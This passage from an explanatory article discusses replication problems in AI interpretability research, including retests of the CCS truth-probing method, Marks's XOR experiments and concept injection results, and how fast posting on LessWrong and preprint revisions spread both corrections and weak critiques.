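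None of the 24 studies was an exact replication, and about two thirds changed more than one aspect of the original study. Mack and colleagues often found it hard to tell what had changed. They recommend that authors list and justify each difference in a table. Such a table would also help with probing studies, where a different layer or token position can reverse a result.

Replicators also need money and access to code, data and computers. Levinstein and Herrmann thank Azaria and Mitchell for sharing code and data, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, for the use of its computers. Grants from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which both support AI safety work, paid for part of their research. Marks released the code for the XOR experiments but warned that writing new code might be quicker than learning to use it.

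The forum LessWrong, where many of these discussions take place, holds a yearly review to pick out older posts that have held up over time. Marks's XOR post became eligible at the end of 2025. The review partly substitutes for journals' judgement, but it doesn't require anyone to rerun an experiment.

### Weak criticism travels fast too

Quick posting helps mistaken critiques as much as it helps mistaken claims. A reader who saw only the null result on concept injection in Llama 3.1 405B might have concluded that Anthropic's finding was wrong, although another team later got positive results with the same model. The list of bugs in the CCS code could also mislead readers, because many of the bugs never affected the published numbers.

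On balance, the CCS case is evidence for fast posting. Within about a year, readers could find a random baseline, a test on negated sentences and a proof that the loss doesn't single out truth, all missing from the original paper. The greater problem was that nothing linked these corrections to the paper. Authors could fix much of this by adding links to known retests when they revise a preprint. The new monthly limit on submissions needn't prevent this, because revisions have a separate, looser limit.
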